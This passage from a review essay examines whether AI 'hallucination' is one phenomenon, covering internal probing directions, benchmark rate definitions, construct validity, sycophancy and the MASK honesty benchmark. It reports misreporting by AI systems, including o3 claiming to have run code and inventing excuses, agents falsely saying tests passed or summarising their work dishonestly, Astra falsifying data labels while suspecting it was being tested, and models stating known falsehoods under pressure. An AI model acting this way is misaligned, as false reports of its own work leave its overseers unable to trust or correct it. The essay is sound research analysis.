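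A score near 0 means the measure almost always ranked the spoiled answers as less suspicious than the correct ones. No measure detected all four faults, so saying that any one measure detects "hallucination" would hide large differences in how well it detects each fault.

Wrong numbers were much easier to detect within one subject. The hidden score reached 0.92 for multiplication alone, but its normal level differed so much between subjects that combining the subjects masked the effect. Yeats and colleagues then compared each answer with copies in which they had changed the number by 1, 2 or 5. Even for the least severe errors, this raised the score for the combined subjects from 0.56 to 0.96. The result comes from artificial data and one small model, but it shows that poor transfer does not by itself prove that the mechanisms differ.

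### One direction for each collection

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found a simpler pattern. They gave three models pairs of factual and hallucinated answers to read, using the labels in three existing collections. They then subtracted the average activations for the factual answers ($\boldsymbol{\mu}_0$) from those for the hallucinated ones ($\boldsymbol{\mu}_1$):

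$$\boldsymbol{\delta} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_1 - \boldsymbol{\mu}_0$$

This single direction separated the two groups with an average AUROC of 0.834, compared with 0.952 for the best simple probe using all the activations. Detection fell to chance when Lee and colleagues removed the direction, but that means little because a linear probe can barely separate any two groups once their averages are equal. The 0.834 is more informative, as is an experiment in which removing the direction made Qwen 2.5 7B more truthful on a multiple-choice test and strengthening it made the model less truthful.

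The direction was different in each collection, so this is weaker evidence for a single mechanism than it first appears. The average cosine similarity between the directions from different collections was only 0.12. When Lee and colleagues divided one collection, TruthfulQA, into two halves on different subjects, the similarity between the halves' directions was 0.85. They infer that each collection contains a different type of hallucination with its own direction.

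Writing style is another possible explanation. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, points out that TruthfulQA's true answers tend to be longer and more cautious than its false ones. Both halves would share that difference. Lee and colleagues showed that length alone is a poor predictor, but they didn't rule out caution. In a small trial, they applied the TruthfulQA direction to answers that a model had written itself, and the AUROC was 0.477, no better than chance. The direction may therefore reflect how people wrote the examples more than how a model makes mistakes.

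A direction that predicts errors does not always help to correct them. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that probes could detect hallucinations but that steering had no measurable effect. Simhi and colleagues' steering did correct some errors, mainly where the model already encoded the correct answer. Steering may work for one type of hallucination and not for another, or the studies may have used different directions and strengths.

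### Sorting hallucinations by their geometry

If different hallucinations leave different traces, researchers could in principle classify them by those traces. *From Prerequisites to Predictions* (Korun, 2026) tested a scheme with three types. In *centre-drift*, a vague prompt leads the model towards common, generic words. In *wrong-well convergence*, the model settles on the wrong meaning of an ambiguous prompt. In a *coverage gap*, the prompt combines ideas that the training data did not combine.

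Korun wrote 15 prompts for each type and ran them 20 times through GPT-2, a very small model from 2019. The results distinguished coverage gaps from the other two types, mainly because the model chose rarer words, but did not reliably distinguish those two from each other. The experiment also did not require any output to be false. For example, one of the prompts for wrong-well convergence was "She picked up the bat and", which has no correct continuation.

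Marín's scheme uses sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate program assigns to a text according to its meaning. The scheme distinguishes answers that ignore their source, answers that introduce foreign material, and wrong answers that closely resemble right ones. Marín predicted that this method could not detect the last type, because "Sydney" and "Canberra" are equally natural replies to a question about Australia's capital. As predicted, the main geometric measure scored close to chance on TruthfulQA. The result is useful for choosing a detector, but embeddings of the finished text contain no direct information about how the model produced it.

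Marín's experiments also give a reason to distrust some popular test sets. In HaluEval, a model wrote the false answers on request, and a simple comparison of embeddings identified them in 88 to 97 per cent of pairs. The figure was only 69 to 78 per cent when a person had answered from incomplete memory. Lee and colleagues used another part of HaluEval, so their probes may partly have detected text written to be false.

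A classification of questions may not hold from one model to another. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) sorts hallucinations into two groups, "Ghost" and "Flickering", which differ in how easy they are to detect. The models LLaDA and Dream both answered the same 347 questions incorrectly, but their errors fell into different groups on 198 of them. Agreement between the models was barely better than chance (kappa of about 0.07). The type of hallucination therefore depended heavily on the model as well as the question, although the sizes of the groups also varied with the method used to compare answers.

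Nearly all of this evidence comes from small open models, and most of it from short factual questions. Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku is the main exception, and a few experiments used models with up to 70 billion parameters. The searches for known-name features and H-Neurons did not cover summaries that contradict their source or agents that misreport their work. To test whether such failures share a mechanism, researchers could find a feature that makes a model invent citations, then weaken it in a coding agent and see whether the agent still reports tests it never ran.

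## What hallucination benchmarks measure

Before researchers can look for a hallucination signal inside a model, they need to know which answers count as hallucinated. They mostly use benchmarks, which are published sets of test questions, to decide this. Developers also use benchmarks to compare models and to support claims that a new model hallucinates less. Each benchmark has its own tasks and its own rule for counting errors, and they may not all measure the same thing.

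### What five benchmarks count

Two well-known benchmarks, SimpleQA and *AA-Omniscience*, consist of short factual questions that a model must answer from knowledge stored in its parameters. Kalai and colleagues used SimpleQA to study abstention. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, drew the 6,000 questions in *AA-Omniscience* from academic and industry sources. The questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering.

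The HalluLens benchmark, by Bang and colleagues, combines questions about Wikipedia subjects with questions about things that don't exist. HalluHard consists of conversations about law, medicine, research and programming in which the model has to cite sources for its claims. The software company Vectara runs a leaderboard for summaries, where a classifier called HHEM is used to check whether each summary agrees with the document it summarizes.

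| Benchmark | What settles whether an answer is right | If the model declines | Closest of the eight failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience | A reference answer from an academic or industry source | No penalty | Misconceptions, outdated facts, answers that a rephrasing corrects |
| SimpleQA | One agreed answer per question | Counted separately, as "not attempted" | The same three |
| HalluLens | Wikipedia, or the fact that the subject doesn't exist | Counts against the model on real subjects and for it on imaginary ones | The imaginary bookstore |
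| HalluHard | The sources the model cites | Leaves no claim to check | Invented citations |
| Vectara's leaderboard | The document, as judged by HHEM | Counted separately | The vaccine summary |

None of the five would catch the coding agent that reported tests it never ran.

On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, introduced in October 2026, a different model leads on each of three measures. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, with 68 per cent of questions right. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 per cent. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54 on a scale from −100 to 100. This score rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and ignores abstentions.

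If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, how often the models were wrong can also be calculated from these figures. Claude Fable 5.1 had a net score of 46, so it must have got about 22 per cent of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon, with a hallucination rate of 11 per cent, must have got about 59 per cent right and about 5 per cent wrong. It gave a partial answer or none to the remaining questions, more than a third of the total.

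Press reports sometimes confuse these measures. In *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, Voss (2026) writes that the model hallucinates "4.2% of the time", but the benchmark's page gives 11 per cent for Carbon and a figure near 4 per cent for Argon. Artificial Analysis calculates these rates by dividing wrong answers by the number of responses that were not correct, so neither is a share of all questions.

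Voss also gives July 2026 results from Vectara's leaderboard, where GPT 5.4 hallucinated in 7 per cent of summaries and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash in 3.3 per cent. These rates can't be compared with those on AA-Omniscience because Vectara divides by all summaries, including those without hallucinations.

### How the choice of rate can reverse a ranking

Suppose two models take the same 100-question test. Model A gets 80 right and 18 wrong, and declines to answer 2. Model B gets 40 right and 20 wrong, and declines to answer 40.

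| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, out of all questions | 80% | 40% |
| Wrong answers, out of all questions | 18% | 20% |
| Wrong answers, out of questions answered (used in HalluLens) | 18 of 98, or 18% | 20 of 60, or 33% |
| Wrong answers, out of responses that were not correct (used in AA-Omniscience) | 18 of 20, or 90% | 20 of 60, or 33% |
| Net score | 62 | 20 |

Model A knows twice as much and makes fewer errors, yet its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience's definition is almost three times as high. (Model B's two rates of 33 per cent match only because it happened to give as many right answers as abstentions.)

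The AA-Omniscience rate estimates how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't produce the right one. This is useful to someone who plans to ask about things the model is unlikely to know. But it is a poor guide to how many falsehoods a user will see, and it can rise when a model improves. If Model A learned the answers to the two questions it declined, it would have 82 right answers and the same 18 wrong ones, but its hallucination rate would rise from 90 to 100 per cent.

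A model can also get a very low rate by declining nearly every question it can't answer correctly, however many those are. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would score zero. On an earlier version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1 per cent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model small enough to run on a phone.

Instructions alone can also change the rate. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment with GPT-5-mini, the hallucination rate, as AA-Omniscience defines it, was 25 per cent without instructions about scoring and 98 per cent after they told the model that abstaining would earn nothing. A hallucination rate therefore describes a model together with its instructions.

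Artificial Analysis publishes accuracy and the net score alongside the hallucination rate. Readers need all three, because any one quoted alone as "the" hallucination score can mislead them. When Gemini 3 Pro topped the first version of the benchmark in 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributed the model's lead mainly to accuracy and noted that hallucination rates remained high.

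### Whether the tests measure one thing

Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is named after. Psychologists have long worried about it because they have to infer personality traits from imperfect questionnaires. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that AI researchers face the same problem when they treat a score on mathematics questions as a measure of mathematical ability.

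A test has *convergent validity* if its results agree with those of other tests of the same thing, and *discriminant validity* if they agree less with those of tests of different things. If hallucination is a single property of models, a model that invents answers on SimpleQA should also tend to write unfaithful summaries, and its SimpleQA errors should predict that tendency better than, say, its mathematics score does.

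Raw correlations can't show this, because better models tend to do better on everything. Kearns found that the usual statistical methods for extracting abilities from benchmark scores often recover little more than the size of the model. A partial correlation corrects for such a common influence. If $r_{xy}$ is the correlation between two hallucination tests across many models, and $r_{xg}$ and $r_{yg}$ are their correlations with general ability, then:

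$$r_{xy \cdot g} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xg}\,r_{yg}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xg}^2)(1 - r_{yg}^2)}}$$

Suppose both tests correlate at 0.8 with general ability. If their correlation with each other is 0.64, the partial correlation is zero, and the tests have nothing in common beyond general ability. If it is 0.80, the partial correlation is 0.44, which would be evidence that they also share something more specific.

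Nobody has yet shown that scores on the main hallucination benchmarks remain correlated across models after correcting for general capability. Without that result, an average of several benchmarks may be no more than a rough measure of how capable a model is. Ravichander and colleagues found that a model's hallucination rate in one domain poorly predicted its rate in another, which is indirect evidence against such a correlation. On Vectara's leaderboard, an older model scores better than a newer and more capable one. This suggests that at least some of these scores don't simply follow general ability, though one pair of models is very weak evidence.

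Discriminant validity is also doubtful, because some hallucination tests appear to measure reasoning. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) counted an output as hallucinated if it was false, illogical or unsupported by clinical evidence in a way that could alter a medical decision. They tested 11 models on seven tasks. Making a model reason step by step reduced hallucinations in 86 per cent of the comparisons. Physicians attributed 64 to 72 per cent of the remaining errors to faulty reasoning about causes or timing rather than to missing knowledge. Counting illogical statements as hallucinations makes this result more likely, but most of these errors could equally be counted as errors in a test of medical reasoning.

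Some tests that aren't called hallucination benchmarks also measure something researchers have called hallucination. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, describes Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026. The exam repeats easy questions in arithmetic, reading and logic many times and gives a model credit only if every answer is right. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, earned credit on 92.4 per cent of the question families. When one right answer was enough, the top twelve models all scored at least 99.3 per cent, so most of the lost points came from questions that models answered correctly only some of the time. This inconsistency is close to what Farquhar and colleagues meant by confabulation.

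A test can also be reliable before anyone knows whether it is valid. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* is a ten-item questionnaire on how trustworthy people find a model's answers. In a trial with 193 participants, ratings on the different items correlated well (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.87, where 1 is perfect consistency). Participants rated the models lower for honest presentation and checkable sources than for factual accuracy. But nobody has compared the ratings with a count of errors, and the correlation might arise because people who were impressed by an answer overall rated it higher on every item.

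### Differences between questions and between models

The choice of tasks can affect benchmark scores more than the differences between models that benchmarks are meant to reveal. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, gave 79 models the same 80 creative tasks, such as writing a story from a sheet of facts or thinking of unusual uses for an object. They scored each response for both imagination (invention that the prompt allowed) and hallucination (content that the prompt did not support). The scoring program used fixed rules and no second language model.

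Benchmark scores vary partly because some tasks are harder for every model and partly because some models are worse at every task. The rest of the variation is a mixture of chance and particular models having trouble with particular tasks. For imagination, Tang and colleagues found that tasks accounted for 74.5 per cent of the variance and models for only 0.41 per cent.

The corresponding shares for hallucination follow from two reliability figures that they report for the 58 models with a complete set of responses. The first, *G*, measures how dependably an average over 80 tasks ranks the models, and the second, $\Phi$, how dependably it gives their absolute level:

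$$G = \frac{v_m}{v_m + v_r/80}, \qquad \Phi = \frac{v_m}{v_m + (v_t + v_r)/80}$$

$v_m$ is the variance between models, $v_t$ is the variance between tasks, and $v_r$ is the remaining variance. With *G* = 0.765 and $\Phi$ = 0.663, the equations give the shares in the last column.

| Source of variance | Imagination | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 74.5% | about 39% |
| Models | 0.41% | about 2.4% |
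| Remainder | about 25% | about 59% |

One response is therefore very weak evidence of how prone a model is to hallucinate. An average over 80 responses is much better, and a *G* of 0.765 is respectable for ranking models. The small share for models doesn't rule out a general tendency to hallucinate, since a single question in an intelligence test is also weak evidence about the person who answers it. But replacing the 80 tasks with a different mixture could change the scores by more than the usual gap between two models. Tang and colleagues warn against comparing absolute scores across sets of tasks.

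The large remainder could mean that different models hallucinate on different tasks. It could also be mostly chance, because each model did each task only once. Repeating the tasks with each model would show how much of it is chance.

Tang and colleagues also define hallucination very broadly. They counted it as a type of hallucination when a model wrote a good program for counting islands on a grid but put some of its reasoning before the answer, because the instructions allowed only the answer. Under this definition, a model that invents facts and a model that ignores formatting rules can get similar scores.

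In the study, models with higher imagination scores tended to have lower hallucination scores, but correcting for general ability weakened the overall correlation from −0.41 to −0.09. The correction may have removed too much, since for some models the measure of ability was an average of imagination scores. After the correction, 22 negative correlations between particular types of imagination and hallucination remained. Human ratings of the same responses gave a correlation of −0.14, too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

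These correlations are all between a type of imagination and a type of hallucination. The same data could show whether models that produce more of one type of hallucination also produce more of the others, a convergent test that the field lacks.

### Findings that expired

Tracking failures over time is another way to see whether they are of one kind. If invented citations, invented software packages and errors about obscure subjects had one cause, addressing that cause should reduce all of them.

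In *The shelf life of LLM findings* (November 2026), Queen and Zou retested 50 widely cited findings about language models. They ran each original set-up on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026, fitted a trend, and estimated how much of the original effect was left at the end of that period. They called a finding *expired* if no more than a fifth of the effect remained.

| Outcome | Findings | Examples |
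|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | Inventing citations, miscounting letters, abandoning a correct answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 | Inventing names of software packages, hallucinating in specialist fields, failing to reverse a known fact |
| Persisted | 8 | Mostly preferences and judgments |
| Strengthened | 3 | Giving praise that follows the user's own preference |

Invented citations declined the most. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55 per cent of the works it cited did not exist. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely made up a reference, though some other recent models still did.

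Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, increased in some ways and decreased in others. Praise that follows the user's preference became stronger, but models became much less likely to give up a correct answer under pressure, and six of the eleven findings on sycophancy and deception no longer held. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model tested gave more arguments for a user's view than against it, but the small increase since 2024 was not statistically significant. These results therefore don't support the conclusion that models stopped inventing references and became more sycophantic in general.

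Different kinds of hallucination have declined at different rates, which is evidence against a single cause. The leading models now rarely invent citations, but their invented package names have only become less common. Ravichander and colleagues searched the training data and found many of the false package names there. This may explain why they persist, since training a model to abstain when it is unsure might do little to remove names it learned from its data.

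This is still weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. A new model differs from its predecessor in size, data and training methods, so we can't tell which change reduced which failure. Developers may also have worked hardest on citations because fake ones were so embarrassing. If so, two failures with the same cause could decline at different rates. All three failures declined, so general improvement may explain part of the trend.

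The results also measure what models do in a test, not how many false references reach readers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 were hallucinated. A separate audit of biomedical papers, reported by Fortune (2026), found at least one fabricated reference in one in 2,828 papers in 2023 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, though not all of these references came from AI.

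The two trends are compatible. The number of fake references in print depends on how many people use AI to write papers, how often the models invent references, and how carefully people check them. If use grows tenfold while the rate of invention halves, the total is five times as large. Many authors also use older or cheaper models than those that top a benchmark, and papers that appeared in early 2026 may have been written many months earlier.

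### How testing changes the category

Developers have strong reasons to improve the scores that customers see. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes AA-Omniscience among the nine benchmarks in its overall model ranking, so a developer can rise in that ranking by reducing wrong answers to short factual questions. A developer gains no similar advantage in the ranking when its model admits that a test never ran.

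The simplest way to exploit a benchmark is to train on its questions. The results from AA-Omniscience show little sign of this. The benchmark keeps some questions private, so a model that had memorized the public ones would score higher on those. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991, and the average difference was 0.2 points.

That comparison can't detect whether a developer has trained a model to abstain on short factual questions in general, because the private questions are of the same kind as the public ones and both scores would rise equally. This would be a real improvement, and the kind that Kalai and colleagues wanted better scoring to encourage. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported at the benchmark's release in November 2025 that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The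 best net score was 13 then, compared with 54 on the current version. But training a model to abstain on short questions may not carry over to long reports, summaries or the work of agents.

Training a model to abstain when it is unsure would change which errors remain. Suppose a model gives 30 wrong answers to 100 questions, of which 20 are guesses and 10 are misconceptions that it repeats with confidence. If this training removes 18 of the guesses, the remaining errors are 2 guesses and 10 misconceptions.

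| | Guesses | Misconceptions | Misconceptions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 10 | 33% |
| After training | 2 | 10 | 83% |

If training removed 60 per cent of a model's hallucinations and left mostly misconceptions, which the model repeats consistently, the developer could truthfully announce a 60 per cent reduction. A detector that looks for answers that vary between attempts might have caught most of the errors before the training, but would miss most of them afterwards. Research on "hallucination" in the new model would then mainly be about misconceptions. This resembles the looping effect Hacking described for psychiatric labels.

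Benchmark makers respond by changing the tests. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis removed the questions that models had largely mastered, so the remaining set depends partly on what the models of 2026 still got wrong. Most models have a lower net score on the new version, although the models did not change.

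## Flattery, deception and safety claims that rest on the category

A benchmark that counts false answers does not record why the model gave them. The model may have lacked the information, told the user what they wanted to hear (sycophancy), or asserted something that it internally represented as false, which researchers call *deception*. A model can improve on one of these failures while getting worse on another, so a claim that fewer hallucinations make a model safer depends on which of these failures count as hallucinations.

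### Three cases on the border

Sycophancy concerns whose wishes an answer follows, and deception concerns whether the model represents the answer as false. Most definitions of hallucination require only that the output be false or unsupported, so one answer can count as all three. For three hard cases, the table gives a result that would point towards each explanation.

| Case | Error | Sycophancy | Deception |
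|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a false premise | The model also affirms the imaginary bookstore when asked neutrally whether it exists | It denies the shop exists when asked neutrally, but accepts it from a user who assumes it does | Its reasoning notes that there is no such shop, and its answer describes one anyway |
| Confident error despite knowledge | The wrong answer appears after a change of wording that favours no answer | It appears only when the user suggests it | The model represents the answer as false and has a reason to give it |
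| Reporting a test that never ran | Asked what the log records, the agent still says that the tests passed | False reports become more common when the user hopes for success | Its reasoning notes that no test ran, and its report says that they passed |

A model can also accept a false premise because it didn't read the evidence. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna, which can search the web, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. The model searched once, received 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, although Enrique Lores had taken over five months earlier. In another test, Gemma 4 31B endorsed outdated claims about sport in 14 of 50 cases when it had to find the right page itself, but in none when the researchers put the page in the prompt. Training such a model to resist pressure from users would probably do little to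 prevent these errors.

When a model has stored the right answer but confidently gives a wrong one, the error is easy to mistake for a lie. In Simhi and colleagues' example, a model named the Arctic fox as Greenland's national animal despite having stored the right answer, but it may not have represented "Arctic fox" as false when it answered.

Even a trace of the right answer inside the model is weak evidence of deception. Walters and colleagues gave three open models a list of facts that named a player's old club, together with the player's current Wikipedia page. They then estimated from the activations in each layer which club the model favoured. When Qwen3 8B wrongly gave the old club, the new one had typically ranked higher in some of the later layers before the old one overtook it near the end. Nothing in the prompt rewarded a false answer, so competition between two sources of information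 is a better explanation than a lie. (The measurements don't show what caused the wrong club to win.)

### Honesty and accuracy in MASK

A test for deception therefore needs some reason for the model to mislead. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement *S* that differs from the model's belief *B*, made so that someone will accept *S* as true. A model is inaccurate if *B* differs from the truth. "Belief" here means the answer a model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie. The misconception about the brain shows how the two measures come apart:

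| What the model believes | What it says under pressure | Accurate? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People use the whole brain | People use the whole brain | Yes | Yes |
| People use the whole brain | People use a tenth of it | Yes | No |
| People use a tenth of it | People use a tenth of it | No | Yes |
| People use a tenth of it | People use the whole brain | No | No |

A test that only compares statements with facts would pass the statement in the last row and fail the honest misconception above it.

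MASK contains 1,500 examples, and each goes through three steps:

1. A *pressure prompt* gives the model a reason to make a false statement, for instance in a press release. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six types, including requests for invented statistics and cases where the model has already said something false and can double down.
2. Neutral questions establish what the model believes. The researchers ask three times, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no.
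3. Another language model extracts the claim from each response, and software compares them. Evasive replies and inconsistent beliefs don't count as lies.

Among ten leading models of the time, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training computation (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). This is good evidence that a test of factual accuracy can't replace a test of honesty. Ren and colleagues call it *safetywashing* when a developer presents a gain in capability, such as this gain in accuracy, as a gain in safety.

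MASK may still count some errors as lies. It builds the motive to deceive into its examples and does not check for it separately in each response. A pressure prompt also changes the wording around the question, and Simhi and colleagues found that such changes can be enough to turn a right answer into a wrong one. A control prompt of similar length with no reason to lie would show how often this happens. Ren and colleagues report that, when asked, models admitted to having lied, but such self-reports are weak evidence unless something else confirms them.

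### Actions that o3 never took

*Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published in April 2025 by the non-profit research lab Transluce, examined a reasoning model from OpenAI. The model often claimed to have run computer code, although it had no tool for doing so in these tests. In one conversation it claimed to have used a laptop. In another it gave a number and claimed to have generated it in Python and checked that it was prime. When the user pointed out that it was not, the model attributed the error to a copying mistake and said that the original number was lost.

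Transluce suggested several possible causes for these falsehoods, which look like lies. Training that rewards correct final answers may not reward a model for admitting that it can't do something. The software also removed o3's earlier reasoning from the context between turns, so when a user asked how it got an answer, o3 no longer had that reasoning and may have made up a plausible account. If so, the first claim and the later excuse had different causes. The model may also have imitated programmers, who would usually have run the code before writing the same sentence.

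A reasoning model's *chain of thought*, the text it writes before answering, can sometimes show which of these explanations is right. Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini to carry out an algorithm exactly as written, a task beyond its abilities. They report that its reasoning on such requests frequently revealed intentional deception. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports a different result for 16 models that worked as agents for dozens to hundreds of hours each. The agents produced many self-serving falsehoods, but the observers never saw one state an intention to lie and then do so, and they declined to call the falsehoods lies. An agent could still have intended to lie without saying so, because a chain of thought may omit things that influenced the answer.

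Later models make fewer such claims. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the testing document released with the model, describes coding tasks chosen to provoke false reports, such as claims that work was finished or that checks had been run. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. In a simpler test where a search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often. Digital Applied (2026) gives figures from an Anthropic system card of June 2026, in which Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work 4.6 per cent of the time, compared with 65.2 per cent for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

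OpenAI lists its results under deception, in a different chapter from hallucinations, though Zhang and colleagues' definition would count a report of an unrun test as a hallucination. Here "deception" also describes a symptom rather than a cause, because OpenAI's test counts misleading statements in the final response. An agent that misread its log could receive the same score as one that ignored it.

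### One name for several kinds of sycophancy

Researchers disagree about what counts as sycophancy, much as they do about hallucination. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 researchers, 94.3 per cent of whom agreed that sycophancy was a significant problem. But when the researchers rated 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic), their individual ratings had a reliability of only 0.184, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

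The average of all their ratings had a reliability of 0.960, but that follows largely from the size of the group. If one rater has reliability *r*, the average of *k* raters has:

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r} = \frac{106 \times 0.184}{1 + 105 \times 0.184} \approx 0.96$$

The average ranking is therefore stable, though any one researcher may set the boundary of sycophancy elsewhere. Most researchers considered unwarranted praise sycophantic (an average of 1.74), while deferential language averaged close to neutral (0.21). Ye and colleagues call sycophancy a fragmented construct, meaning that studies use one label for behaviours that differ in form, mechanism and measurement. Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model tested on the SycEval benchmark, which tests whether a model gives way when a user disputes a fact, but as the least sycophantic on the ELEPHANT benchmark, which examines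 personal advice.

Some evidence suggests that different forms of sycophancy share a common element. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) asked people to rate chatbots and found three components (uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement), with correlations between 0.27 and 0.62. A general factor accounted for about 70 per cent of the variance in total scores. But the scale measures how sycophantic a chatbot seems to people, and a user who dislikes the chatbot's manner may rate it badly on every item.

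An overall rate can also combine different causes. In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, Pokharel and Agrawal (2026) asked three models multiple-choice questions in six languages and then challenged their answers, for instance by saying that most people disagreed. They separated cases where a model abandoned a right answer ("true sycophancy") from those where it abandoned a wrong one ("uninformed deference"). The table gives shares of all trials for two of the models.

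| Model and questions | Abandoned a right answer | Abandoned a wrong answer | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 23.4% | 41.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 22.9% | 26.9% | 49.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 28.2% | 23.9% | 52.1% |

Pokharel and Agrawal describe the first and last rows as similar totals with different causes, though 12 points is a sizeable gap. The two TruthfulQA rows support their argument better. Llama changed its answer far more often than Qwen, but almost all of the difference came from questions Llama had initially got wrong.

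"Uninformed deference" is a harsh name for some of these changes, since a model that has given a wrong answer ought to reconsider it. For both types, telling the model to reason first or to think in English worked better than telling it to resist pressure. Under the intervention test, this similarity counts against separating them.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found a sharper division by varying what the user said. They replayed conversations with eleven leading models, with and without the user's objection. On moral questions, a user who stated the opposite opinion moved GPT-5-mini's verdict by 38.1 percentage points, while a mild challenge that stated no opinion moved it by only 4.7. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13.1 and 21.7. Rankings of ten of the models under the two kinds of objection had an average correlation of −0.01, although rankings within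 each kind agreed closely. On arithmetic, one model recalculated and corrected itself under pressure, while another abandoned right answers without showing working.

Gao and colleagues linked H-Neurons to over-compliance, which could contribute to both sycophancy and hallucination. An explanation based on over-compliance would also have to account for why the sycophancy and hallucination rankings are unrelated.

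### From a lower rate to a safer model

System cards use all three words, and readers can easily treat the results as one. The Next Web (2026) wrote that some of GPT-6 Astra's safety results had improved, and gave as an example a fall in its hallucination rate from 12.2 to 4.2 per cent. OpenAI itself was more cautious. None of the seven main points in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) is about hallucination. To get from a lower rate to a safer model, someone would need to accept six premises:

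1. The hallucination rate fell on a particular test.
2. The model now makes fewer errors of that type outside the test.
3. Other types of hallucination have become rarer too.
4. The improvement holds when the model works as an agent.
5. It holds where errors do the most damage.
6. No other failure has grown enough to cancel the benefit.

There is good evidence that factual errors have fallen. OpenAI reports in its system card that Astra makes "substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol". The test used ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error, and OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

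It is less certain that the fall extends beyond the test, because OpenAI took the questions from conversations that went wrong with earlier models. A new model with just as many weak points would do better on these questions if its weak points were in different places. Users also report only the errors they notice, so the test probably contains few misconceptions that the users shared.

In at least one recent model, improvement on some types of hallucination did not carry over to another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, states that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to "hallucinate inputs, or falsely claim to have completed tasks". But on factual questions without access to sources, it abstained less often than Mythos 5, "giving both more correct and more incorrect answers". Whether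 hallucination rose or fell therefore depends on which result a reader uses. Mythos 5.1 differs from Mythos 5 in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate causes, but it does show that the rate of one type of hallucination can't stand for the rates of the others.

For agents, developers have better evidence than a hallucination rate because they test some failures directly, as OpenAI did with false reports. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But at the two highest settings, Astra's reasoning included statements that it might be in a test in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, so Apollo did not regard the low rates as substantial evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

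High-stakes use depends on how harmful each failure is as well as how common. If a model has $n_k$ opportunities for failure of type *k*, fails at a rate $r_k$, and does harm $h_k$ each time, then:

$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_k n_k\, r_k\, h_k$$

Suppose that a new model gives fewer wrong answers to ordinary questions but misreports its work as an agent slightly more often:

| | Opportunities | Rate before | Rate after | Harm per failure | Harm before | Harm after |
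|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 10,000 | 12% | 4% | 1 | 1,200 | 400 |
| Agents' reports | 100 | 1% | 2% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| **Total** | | | | | **2,200** | **2,400** |

The overall failure rate falls by about two thirds, but the expected harm rises by 9 per cent. The number of opportunities can also change if people trust the new model with work they used to check.

The last premise needs evidence from outside the hallucination tests. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to say things it knows are false when it judges the harm to be low. OpenAI reports that Astra's chain of thought is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. That makes it harder to tell a deceptive report from a mistaken one, even if both are now rarer.

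### Two opposite mistakes

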